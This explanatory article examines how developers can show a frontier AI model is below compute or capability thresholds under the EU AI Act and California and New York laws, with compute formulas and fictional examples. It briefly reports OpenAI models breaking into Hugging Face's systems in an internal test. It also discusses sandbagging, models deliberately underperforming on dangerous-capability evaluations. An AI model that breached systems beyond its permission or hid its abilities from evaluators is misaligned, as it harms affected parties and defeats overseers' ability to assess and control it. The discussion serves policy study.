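# Evidence that a frontier AI model falls below a capability or compute threshold

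## What it means to say a model is below a threshold

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2023, governments and AI companies have adopted rules that apply to only some of these models, usually those that reach a threshold, which may be an amount of computing power, a dangerous ability or a level of expected harm. Developers have to test, secure and report on models above the threshold, but most of these duties don't apply to models below it. A *below-threshold claim* is the claim that a named model does not reach a given threshold. How hard it is to support depends a great deal on what the threshold measures.

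### Training compute

Training a model involves running it over a large body of data and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, a little at a time. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. An NVIDIA A100, an AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than half a million of these chips a week at that speed, and longer in practice because chips rarely reach it.

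A *cumulative* count of training compute includes the first large training run and every other activity meant to raise the model's capability, such as fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) and generating synthetic training data.

### Three kinds of threshold

A *compute threshold* is a fixed amount of training compute above which a rule applies or a presumption arises. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at a tenth of that, 10^25 FLOP, and a developer may contest the presumption that arises above it.

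A *capability threshold* is a described ability that makes extra safeguards necessary. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has a level called "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explained in September 2026 that a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws in many kinds of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing the individual steps. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level.

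A *risk threshold* is a level of expected harm, stated as likelihood and severity, that an activity must not exceed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes its examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

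AI law has so far been vaguer. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, California's act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to outcomes such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people. This definition gives a number for severity but not for likelihood. It also determines what developers must assess and disclose, but doesn't set a limit they must stay under.

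Regulators start with compute because it is easy to count and developers know it early. The European Commission notes in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that developers plan and allocate computing resources before a large training run begins, so they can estimate the total in advance. Compute also combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders, such as the companies that rent out the chips, can check the figure without learning the developer's secrets. Capability tests lack these advantages because they can't be run until there is a model to test.

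Regulators, though, care about what a model enables people to do, or what it might do on its own. Compute is a partial guide to capability, which is itself a partial guide to risk, so Koessler and colleagues call compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk. Relying on compute can lead regulators to overestimate or underestimate what a model can do. One of the Commission's examples is a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the amount at which the Commission would normally expect a model to be general-purpose. The model isn't general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech. Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with less compute over time. The text of California's act in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes a related finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier,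 may in future pose significant catastrophic risk.

For these reasons, Heim and Koessler want to use compute only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. The safeguards a model needs would then depend on its capabilities. Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds to help set the capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision. Under this scheme, a developer who shows that a model is below a compute threshold has shown that the filter does not select it, but has not shown whether it is dangerous.

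Some thresholds also change over time. The EU's underlying test is whether a model matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the European Commission does not interpret this as a fixed level.

### What turns on the answer

The developer of a model above the EU threshold must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can enforce these duties by evaluating models itself, restricting access to them, and fining developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

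Company policies can be as burdensome in practice. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded only that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it placed the model at that level some weeks later. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the August conclusion led OpenAI to pause all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the model's parameters. OpenAI also promised to have government agencies and independent safety organisations evaluate the model's cyber capabilities before release. The company was tightening its monitoring in any case, after other OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules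 after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of compute.

OpenAI adopted these restrictions while the evidence was still inconclusive. Under a different policy, the same evidence could have left Astra classified as below the threshold until someone proved otherwise.

### Why a failed test is weaker evidence than a passed one

One success in a fair test is enough to show that a model can write a working exploit. A failure has at least two possible explanations: the model lacks the ability, or the test did not bring it out.

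CeSIA's *Limitations*, part of a textbook from a French AI safety centre, describes how GPT-4 at first appeared unable to play the video game Minecraft. Researchers on a project called Voyager then built software that queried GPT-4 in a more suitable way, and it played, although they had not altered the model. Google's Gemini translated sentences from Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers that was almost certainly absent from its training data, after researchers put a grammar book and a dictionary into its input. An evaluator who left out the books would probably have recorded a failure. CeSIA also cites research in which even trivial changes to the format of the examples in a prompt shifted performance by up to 76 percent.

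*Elicitation* is the work of bringing out a model's full ability in a test, through prompting, tools, extra computation or fine-tuning. It largely determines how strong the evidence from a failed test is. A failure is strong evidence that the ability is absent if a model with the ability would almost certainly have passed, but weak evidence if such a model would often have failed because of a clumsy prompt, a missing tool or a short time limit. Repeating the same test may not help much, since a missing tool will spoil every attempt. A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

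CeSIA concludes that evaluations "cannot conclusively prove the absence" of a dangerous capability. This is logically correct, but it is a less serious problem than it sounds. Regulators approve cars even though no crash test proves that a car is safe in every possible collision. A developer can hope to *rule out* a capability, which means showing, to a stated standard, that the model does not have it. This is weaker than proving that the model could never have it. The strength of the evidence depends on the standard and on how unlikely a model with the capability would be to fail the test by accident.

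Claims about compute mostly avoid this difficulty. A developer counts operations that took place, so a complete log is equally good evidence whether the total is above or below the threshold. It may still be uncertain whether the log is complete.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The model did not do X in our tests" is a report of what happened when one version of a model was tested with certain prompts and tools over a limited time, and it can be true even if the test was poor.

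"The model cannot do X" is a much stronger claim, because it covers what people could get the model to do with more patience than the testers, better tools and the means to fine-tune it. Refusals do not support this claim, because a chatbot that declines to write malware may be able to write it once somebody removes the safeguards. To support the claim with test results, developers need an *inability argument*, a structured case that the model is too weak to cause a given harm even with its safeguards removed.

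The claim that a model adds no unacceptable risk is about the world as well as the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes measuring how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harm, compared with the tools the actor already has. A novice who reads an explanation of uranium enrichment still has no centrifuges, but a state with laboratories and trained staff may lack only the knowledge the model supplies. The same model, with the same test scores, can therefore pose a small risk when used by one actor and a large risk when used by another, and a claim about risk that names neither an actor nor a harm is hard to assess.

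Two biology studies that CSIS cites show that a model's capability can be a poor guide to the risk it poses. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants worked in a real laboratory, and access to frontier models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed the multi-stage work. The models therefore helped people write a protocol, but there is no good evidence that they helped people carry one out. However, the laboratory trial could have missed a modest effect because of its size, and newer models have since overtaken the ones it tested.

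### Kinds of evidence, and who pays for mistakes

*Model-specific evidence* comes from testing or measuring the model itself. *Category-level evidence* concerns a class of models, or one similar model, and supports a conclusion about a model that has had little or no testing. If the comparison is with one model that evaluators have already assessed, that model is the *reference model*.

The same fact can be either kind of evidence, depending on the claim it supports. A count of the operations in a model's training run is model-specific evidence about its compute. If the developer argues from that count that the model is too weak to help build a weapon, the count is category-level evidence, because the inference rests on how other models with similar compute have performed.

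Developers have good reasons to want category-level evidence. Thorough testing is slow and expensive. In one evaluation of AI research ability that CeSIA cites, the human comparison group alone spent more than 568 hours on seven tasks. Developers also have no finished model to test until training is complete. But dangerous abilities can depend on details that differ between similar models, such as their training data or the tools they can use. The hardest question about below-threshold claims is when evidence about other models can replace a test of the model itself. The answer depends on the kind of threshold and how serious a mistake would be.

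The *burden of proof* determines who must supply the evidence and who loses if it is inconclusive. The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be to establish the claim. The two can vary independently. A regulator might put the burden on the developer but accept fairly weak evidence, or it might carry the burden itself and have to meet a demanding standard before imposing any duty.

A *false negative* is a model classed as below the threshold when it is above it, and a *false positive* is the reverse. A false positive makes the developer pay for tests and security the model did not need, and makes users wait longer for it. Heim and Koessler worry about this burden particularly for smaller companies, more of which will cross any fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper. A false negative mostly harms people outside the company who had no part in the decision, such as the victims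 of a cyberattack or a released pathogen. Where the possible harm is grave and irreversible, this is a strong reason to demand more evidence for a claim that a model is below the threshold than for a claim that it is above.

It also matters who gathers the evidence. Usually the developer does, and a false positive harms the developer directly, while others bear part of the harm from a false negative. CeSIA says this gives developers a direct financial incentive to appear below thresholds, and notes that they can make today's models underperform selectively on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general scores up. Outsiders often have little way to check. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that several civil society groups complained in a November 2026 open letter that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU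 to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about compute use and test results.

### A fictional model

The worked examples use two invented models, Wren and Heron, from the same developer and model family. Wren has 100 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 14 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Heron is larger. Evaluators have fully assessed Heron against the thresholds that apply to it but have not yet done the same for Wren. The developer wants to rely on Heron's results instead of repeating every test on Wren.

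## Who has to prove it under the law

Under the EU's AI Act, the burden of proof depends on whether a model is above the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If it is, the developer has to persuade the European Commission that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. If it's below the threshold, the developer files nothing, and the Commission has to find any mistake. Under the newer American state laws, the question doesn't arise, because evidence of low capability doesn't exempt a model.

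### Above 10^25 FLOP

The AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models fall on the *provider* of a "model with systemic risk". The provider is, roughly, the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market. A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

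According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the text of the law as of July 2026, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This presumption holds until someone gives good enough reasons against it. The Commission therefore does not have to test a model above this threshold before the provider takes on the extra duties.

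According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the procedure starts when the provider notifies the Commission, which it must do within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Providers usually learn this before the model crosses the threshold, so the notification can be due before training begins. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission asks providers for the estimated compute to two significant figures and an explanation of how they estimated it.

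The provider may send, with the notification, "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model exceptionally does not present systemic risks. The Commission expects these arguments to include what the provider knows about the model's achieved or anticipated capabilities. Benchmark results can be actual or forecast, and a forecast can come from a scaling analysis, which extrapolates from smaller training runs to a larger one. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe:

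- the model's architecture, number of parameters and training techniques
- the number of training examples, and how the provider selected and processed the data
- the types of input and output, the tools the model is likely to use, and how much text it can take in at once.

A provider that notifies the Commission before training has no finished model to test, so it must base its forecasts on how other models turned out, which is category-level evidence. EU law therefore already lets providers submit evidence about other models in place of a test, at least in the sense that the Commission will read it. The guidelines do not specify how accurate a forecast must be, or how much weight it has relative to a later test of the finished model.

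### How strong the arguments must be

The provider bears the burden of proof. Article 52 requires the Commission to reject the provider's arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider has not shown that the model is free of systemic risk. If the evidence is inconclusive, the model therefore remains classified as having systemic risk.

The guidelines describe the standard of proof in stronger terms than Article 52 does. Under the guidelines, the European Commission will ask whether a provider's arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption about capabilities, but the word "manifestly" is not in Article 52. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a provider could go to court and argue that the Commission had demanded more proof than the Act requires.

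The same word appears in an older EU law, the Digital Markets Act, which regulates very large online platforms. That law also lets a company whose service exceeds certain numerical thresholds contest the resulting presumption. In September 2023 the Commission accepted such arguments for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser. It rejected arguments from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the EU's General Court upheld that decision in July 2024. The companies that met this demanding standard had evidence about services that already had users and competitors, whereas a provider forecasting the abilities of an untrained model has less evidence to use.

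Under the guidelines, a provider can argue either that its model lacks high-impact capabilities or that the model has them but still poses no systemic risk. The Commission makes the second argument very hard by refusing to count mitigations, whether already in place or only planned. A provider cannot take a model out of the category by training it to refuse dangerous requests, because in the Commission's view the model still poses the risks that the refusals are meant to control. The provider can use the same safeguards to meet its duties once the model is in the category. The guidelines give no example of a highly capable model for which the second argument would succeed, so in practice a provider will probably have to argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities.

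That argument is about how the model compares with others. The Commission will judge whether a model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. It will look at forecast or achieved benchmark scores and how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Scores that put a model at the frontier in 2024 might leave it well behind in 2026.

This makes the EU claim easier to support than the claim that a model cannot help build a weapon. A provider can use ordinary benchmark scores to show that its model is weaker than the best ones, without establishing that any particular ability is absent. But the EU claim also proves less, because if the most advanced models can find and exploit serious software flaws, a model somewhat behind them may be able to as well. As the frontier moves, a model could also no longer count among the most advanced without becoming any less dangerous.

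### What happens while the Commission decides

Contesting the classification does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition for classification. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end only when the provider learns of the decision, and the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to decide.

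Before a rejection, the provider has a right to see a draft of the decision, to be heard and to have access to its file. The Commission must give reasons for its decision, whatever the outcome. The provider must still perform its duties, and pay for them, while it waits. A company that expects its next model to be more capable may see little point in contesting the classification of this one.

Testing during this period can also change the evidence. A provider might begin with a forecast that its model will be unremarkable, then have to run evaluations that show whether the forecast was right. Suspending the provider's duties would remove much of the pressure to find out, which is a good reason for the rule besides caution.

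### Below 10^25 FLOP

A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold does not have to notify the European Commission. The Commission expects it to monitor its actual and expected compute closely, during training and throughout the model's life, and to notify if the total reaches 10^25 FLOP. If the developer of Wren, the smaller of the two fictional models, estimates its training compute at just under the threshold, the Commission receives no figure, description of the method or test results. It therefore has no document in which it could find that the developer had left part of the training out of the estimate.

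A model below the compute threshold can still belong in the category, because Article 51 classifies a model by its capabilities, and compute only creates a presumption about those capabilities. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP that matched the most advanced models would have high-impact capabilities, and its provider would have the extra duties. But the Commission ties notification to the events that create a presumption, which for now are crossing the compute threshold and making certain large modifications to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The provider of a small but unusually capable model could therefore have the duties without having to notify the Commission.

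The Commission could narrow this gap by adding benchmarks to Article 51 through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, but that does not seem imminent. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported on an internal Commission note, seen by the news service MLex, that listed work on systemic-risk criteria among the items the Commission had "de-prioritised".

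Without a notification, the Commission relies mainly on designation, which lets it place a model in the category on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, an advisory body of independent experts. It must use the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of these provisions, reproduces a recital that gives as examples the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the types of input and output, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. The annex also lists the number of parameters, compute and benchmark results. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

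Several of these criteria have little to do with what a model can do in a laboratory. The number of users, for example, matters because a fault in a widely used model can spread through many products. Even if a provider proved that its model was mediocre, the model could still, in principle, be designated because of its reach.

A provider whose model is designated takes on the duties when it learns of the decision. It can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the provider should have notified the Commission and didn't, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider, and the duties apply from when the model met the condition for classification.

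The Commission carries the burden of proof until it designates a model. It has to conclude that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and if the evidence is inconclusive, the model stays outside the category. Two models could have identical, rather ambiguous test results, with one trained using 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the other using 1.1 × 10^25, about 20% more. The first would be outside the category unless the Commission showed that it belonged there, while the second would be inside unless its provider showed that it did not.

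### How the Commission can find out

According to an article on the legal news site Mondaq, Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and further information from providers of general-purpose models to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also fine providers for ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or obstructing an evaluation.

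LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* describes draft rules that would let the Commission obtain source code and weights (the model's parameters) when evaluating a model, as well as ordinary access through a programming interface. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so it does not have to rely only on providers' statements, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise.

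All of this depends on someone first suspecting that a model belongs in the category. When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission opened a confidential reporting tool for people who work with providers, and a separate channel for companies that build products on other firms' models. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the scientific panel has 60 experts. An employee who knows that the compute log is incomplete is probably more likely than any of them to notice a false claim about compute. The panel is more likely to notice a model whose public performance seems too good for its category.

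Staffing may be the tighter limit on the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Some models may escape the procedure because they never reach the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that this leaves open to interpretation whether the duties cover a model that a company only tests internally. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were in internal testing. The duties can begin before release, since a company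 may have to notify the Commission before training ends, and the Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its first large training run. But a requirement to notify the Commission of models on their way to market does not settle whether the duties cover a model that the company never intends to release.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release, and went to developers including some of the most advanced. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published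 summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office.

These requests mostly concerned how providers carry out their existing duties, and the published accounts mention no demand for compute figures from companies that had filed no notification. But Mätzler concludes that the Office expects providers to have checked their models against the criteria for systemic risk. A company that had never estimated its compute would then be in a weak position if the Office asked for the figure.

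The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Its August 2026 announcement and its later account of the scientific panel's work, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (25 November), don't mention such a list, a designation, or a provider contesting its classification. These may still exist, since notifications and the arguments sent with them can be confidential. The AI Office must have some working idea of which companies are covered, because providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties, according to Mätzler. The Commission did not name the recipients when it confirmed the requests on 1 September, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

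Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a model is missing from the category because it is below the compute threshold, because the Commission accepted its provider's arguments, or because nobody notified the Commission about it. A public list would help, and so would publishing the reasons whenever the Commission accepts a provider's arguments. Other companies could then see what evidence was good enough.

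The threshold is under review. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission would brief member states in September 2025 on plans for an update, and that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on local firms. The internal note of February 2026 listed the review as a priority for the year. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although he expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months. The figure was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026.

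If the threshold stays the same while training runs grow, the presumption will cover more models that are far from the frontier. More providers will then have a good case for contesting the presumption, and the Commission will have to read their arguments. If the Commission raises the threshold, it will have fewer cases to read, but providers will no longer notify it about the models that the presumption stops covering.

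### American laws

California came close to adopting a procedure that would have let a developer clear a model by showing that it lacked dangerous abilities. SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and also models that developers could reasonably expect to perform similarly on common benchmarks. A model trained with less compute could therefore still be covered.

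A developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by making a "positive safety determination". This was a finding that the developer could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability. The bill defined a hazardous capability as one that would make certain harms significantly easier to cause, including mass casualties from weapons and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer had to allow a reasonable margin for safety and consider how people might modify the model after training.

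Before training, the developer would consider whether it could make the determination. One permitted basis was that the new model would score lower, on every relevant benchmark, than either a model outside the bill's scope that manifestly lacked hazardous capabilities or another model that already had a determination. If the developer could not make the determination before training, it could test the finished model and try again. In either case, it had to certify the result to a new state office under penalty of perjury.

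The bill gave category-level evidence a much larger role than EU law does. A developer with a suitable comparison could have cleared a model before training it, without the state's prior approval. However, the developer would still have had its duties under the bill if its determination was unreasonable. The comparison also relied on benchmarks of general performance, which can miss a specialised ability trained into an otherwise weaker model.

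Legislators removed the exemption before passing the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, and wrote that smaller, specialised ones might prove equally or more dangerous. His objection was to using size as the test, so it would apply equally to a law with no exemption.

SB 53, which California adopted a year later, has no comparable procedure. A developer that trains a model above 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer", and becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large frontier developers have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, while smaller ones have lighter duties, such as publishing a report when they release a model. A developer can publish proof in its report that a model above 10^26 operations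 has low capability, but the law still applies to the developer and the model.

California also has no official who can designate a dangerous model below the threshold, as the Commission can in the EU. The state's Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them. Until it does, whatever a model can do, its developer only needs to show that its count is below 10^26 to keep it outside the law.

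New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also define coverage by compute and revenue, so evidence of low capability does not exempt a high-compute model from either law. Huxiu points out that the Illinois law expressly covers developing models as well as releasing them, although the main disclosure duties still arise at deployment. According to the same commentary, the state controls the training process indirectly, through assessments of the risks of internal use and annual third-party audits.

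The state laws can do without a procedure for contesting coverage partly because they require less of developers. Most of their duties involve publishing plans, assessing risks and reporting incidents, which a developer of a harmless model can do fairly cheaply. SB 1047 would have required far more, including the ability to shut a model down completely, so developers had more reason to want an exemption. The revenue threshold in the newer laws also serves some of the exemption's purpose, because it spares small companies the heaviest duties without anyone having to judge what their models can do.

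### Where the burden should fall

The usual argument for placing the burden of proof on developers is that they have the information. Nearly everything the Commission asks for under its guidelines, from data processing to training techniques, originates with the developer. Wasil, Clymer, Krueger and colleagues (2024) argue in *Affirmative Safety* that companies developing high-risk AI should have to make a positive case that their activities keep risk below an acceptable level, as operators do in other dangerous industries. A regulator that has to prove danger first may be able to do so only after the harm has happened, and some of the possible harms are irreversible.

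Incentives also favor putting the burden of proof on the developer. A developer that benefits from inconclusive evidence has little reason to pay for a test that might settle the question. If the developer has the burden, it loses the exemption it wanted when its test is weak. But this works only if someone competent reads the evidence. A developer can meet a formal burden with a long document that nobody at the regulator has time to check.

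Critics of SB 1047 thought developers could not meet its burden of proof. Ball (2024), in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, wrote that the bill would apply the precautionary principle to all AI development and effectively outlaw new open-source models. The burden is hardest to meet for a developer that publishes its model's parameters, because anyone can then fine-tune the model and the developer has to consider modifications it will never see.

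A fair reply to this objection is that the bill asked developers to "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, which did not require certainty. The option of comparing a model with ones already cleared would also have helped developers whose models were clearly less capable than those. It offered much less to a frontier developer, which would have no stronger cleared model to point to. But the bill's duties were meant to apply to a frontier developer that cannot reasonably exclude mass-casualty capabilities. The objection is more persuasive against applying the same burden to every model that passes a fixed amount of compute.

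Cost is a stronger objection for smaller firms. A large company can assign a team to write the arguments, while a start-up may have to take engineers off its product. France and Germany would address this by raising the EU threshold. According to Bertuzzi, experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, support revising the threshold and adding a mechanism for rebuttal. A higher threshold would spare the small firms below it from having to prove anything, and a workable rebuttal procedure would help those still above it. The risk of raising the threshold, as Newsom identified, is that a smaller model may turn out to be dangerous. That risk matters more if the Commission lacks the staff to find such models itself.

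Moving the burden also leaves open who decides what counts as good evidence. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that providers still make many of these decisions themselves, including what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing. For example, when OpenAI tested Astra for dangerous abilities, it counted refusals as successes, so Astra would have looked more capable if it declined to answer. Martino Lena considers this defensible, but calls it a choice about which error to prefer and notes that OpenAI did not have to identify it as a choice.

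She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points at which developers make such choices, so that outsiders can compare and challenge them. This would help most with providers that already submit evidence. It would do little about providers just below 10^25 FLOP, which make the same kinds of choices when deciding what to include in their count but have no duty to send the Commission the result. The Commission could require those providers to submit a short notice with their estimate and method, starting at some fraction of the threshold, such as half. This would take little effort. The full burden of showing low capability would still fall only on providers above the threshold, but the Commission would at least know which models had come close.

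## Estimating and checking training compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute from the chips used to train it or from the model's design. The European Commission describes both methods in the annex to its 2025 guidelines and lets developers use either. The arithmetic is simple, but deciding which work belongs in the total is harder, and convincing an outsider that nothing is missing is harder still.

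### Two formulas

The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

C = N · L · H · U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, and L is how long they ran, in seconds. H is the theoretical peak performance of one chip, in FLOP per second. U is utilisation, the average share of that peak that the chips reached. If the number of chips changed during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

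A chip's peak speed depends on the number format it uses. An A100 can perform 19.5 trillion operations per second in one 32-bit format and 312 trillion in 16-bit formats, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). A developer that used the wrong peak could misestimate its training compute by a factor of 16. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

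Utilisation is usually the least certain of the four numbers. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, and before training starts, a developer can only predict how much. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation when it estimates the compute of an image model from 200,000 chip-hours on A100s.

The architecture-based method counts the operations that the model's design requires. In training, each token goes through a forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and a backward pass, which determines how to adjust the parameters. The developer multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each one. Most language models are transformers, and in a dense transformer every parameter takes part in processing every token. For large models of this kind the Commission gives an approximation:

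C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the sum of roughly two operations per parameter in the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and four in the backward pass.

D counts repeated tokens each time they are used. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained 164 times on the same 61 billion tokens counts as having trained on about 10 trillion. Parameter count alone is a poor guide to total training compute. Another example has 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is more than the 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP used for a model six times its size trained on far less text.

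The approximation leaves out computation that grows with the length of the input. The Commission treats this computation as negligible if the number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens the model processes at once. For a model that processes a million tokens at once, that threshold is about 83,000 parameters, so practically every language model meets the condition. A developer that trains heavily on very long documents should probably count this computation separately even if its model meets the condition.

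The Commission offers 6 · P · D only for dense models and does not mention *sparse* ones, which use only some of their parameters to process each token. Its general rule, under which the developer counts the operations in each pass, still covers them. Parameters that a token skips add no operations, so P should be the number of *active* parameters, those used for each token. For example, a sparse model with a trillion parameters, 100 billion of them active, trained on 14 trillion tokens has a training compute of about 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all trillion parameters would give 8.4 × 10^25, which is ten times too high and would wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

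### What belongs in the total

The Commission doesn't try to list every activity that belongs in the cumulative total, but its guidelines tell developers to count:

- pre-training, fine-tuning and any other work that directly updates the model's parameters
- generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer discards
- training any existing weights that the developer merged, averaged or used as a starting point.

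Developers need not count:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- training a parent model for *distillation*, in which one model learns from another's outputs
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers
- evaluations and red-teaming
- exploratory research, and failed experiments with synthetic data, that taught the staff something but added nothing to the model directly
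- recomputing intermediate results to save memory.

Some of these distinctions can greatly change a model's total. Suppose that the developer of Wren, the smaller fictional model, had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train Heron, the larger one. The developer could pass on some of what Heron learned by training Wren on Heron's outputs or by starting Wren from Heron's weights. If it used the outputs, it could leave Heron's training out of Wren's total and would count only the compute used to generate the outputs, if they stayed private. If it used the weights, Heron's training would count and Wren would be far above the threshold.

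The Commission excludes the compute used to generate public synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish that data from other public data. Read literally, this exclusion would let a developer omit the compute used to generate its own synthetic data by publishing the data, although doing so would also give competitors the data.

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to drop the rule on private synthetic data. It argued that developers rarely train on an entire synthetic dataset and cannot isolate the compute used to generate the part they keep. The Commission in effect replied that the discarded part counts too. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find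 the 10. A developer can therefore add up the compute for whole generation jobs without tracing individual samples. The objection still has some force where several models share a dataset, because the Commission does not explain how to divide the compute among them.

The submission also pointed out that there is no standard way to measure training compute. Two honest developers could report different figures for the same run.

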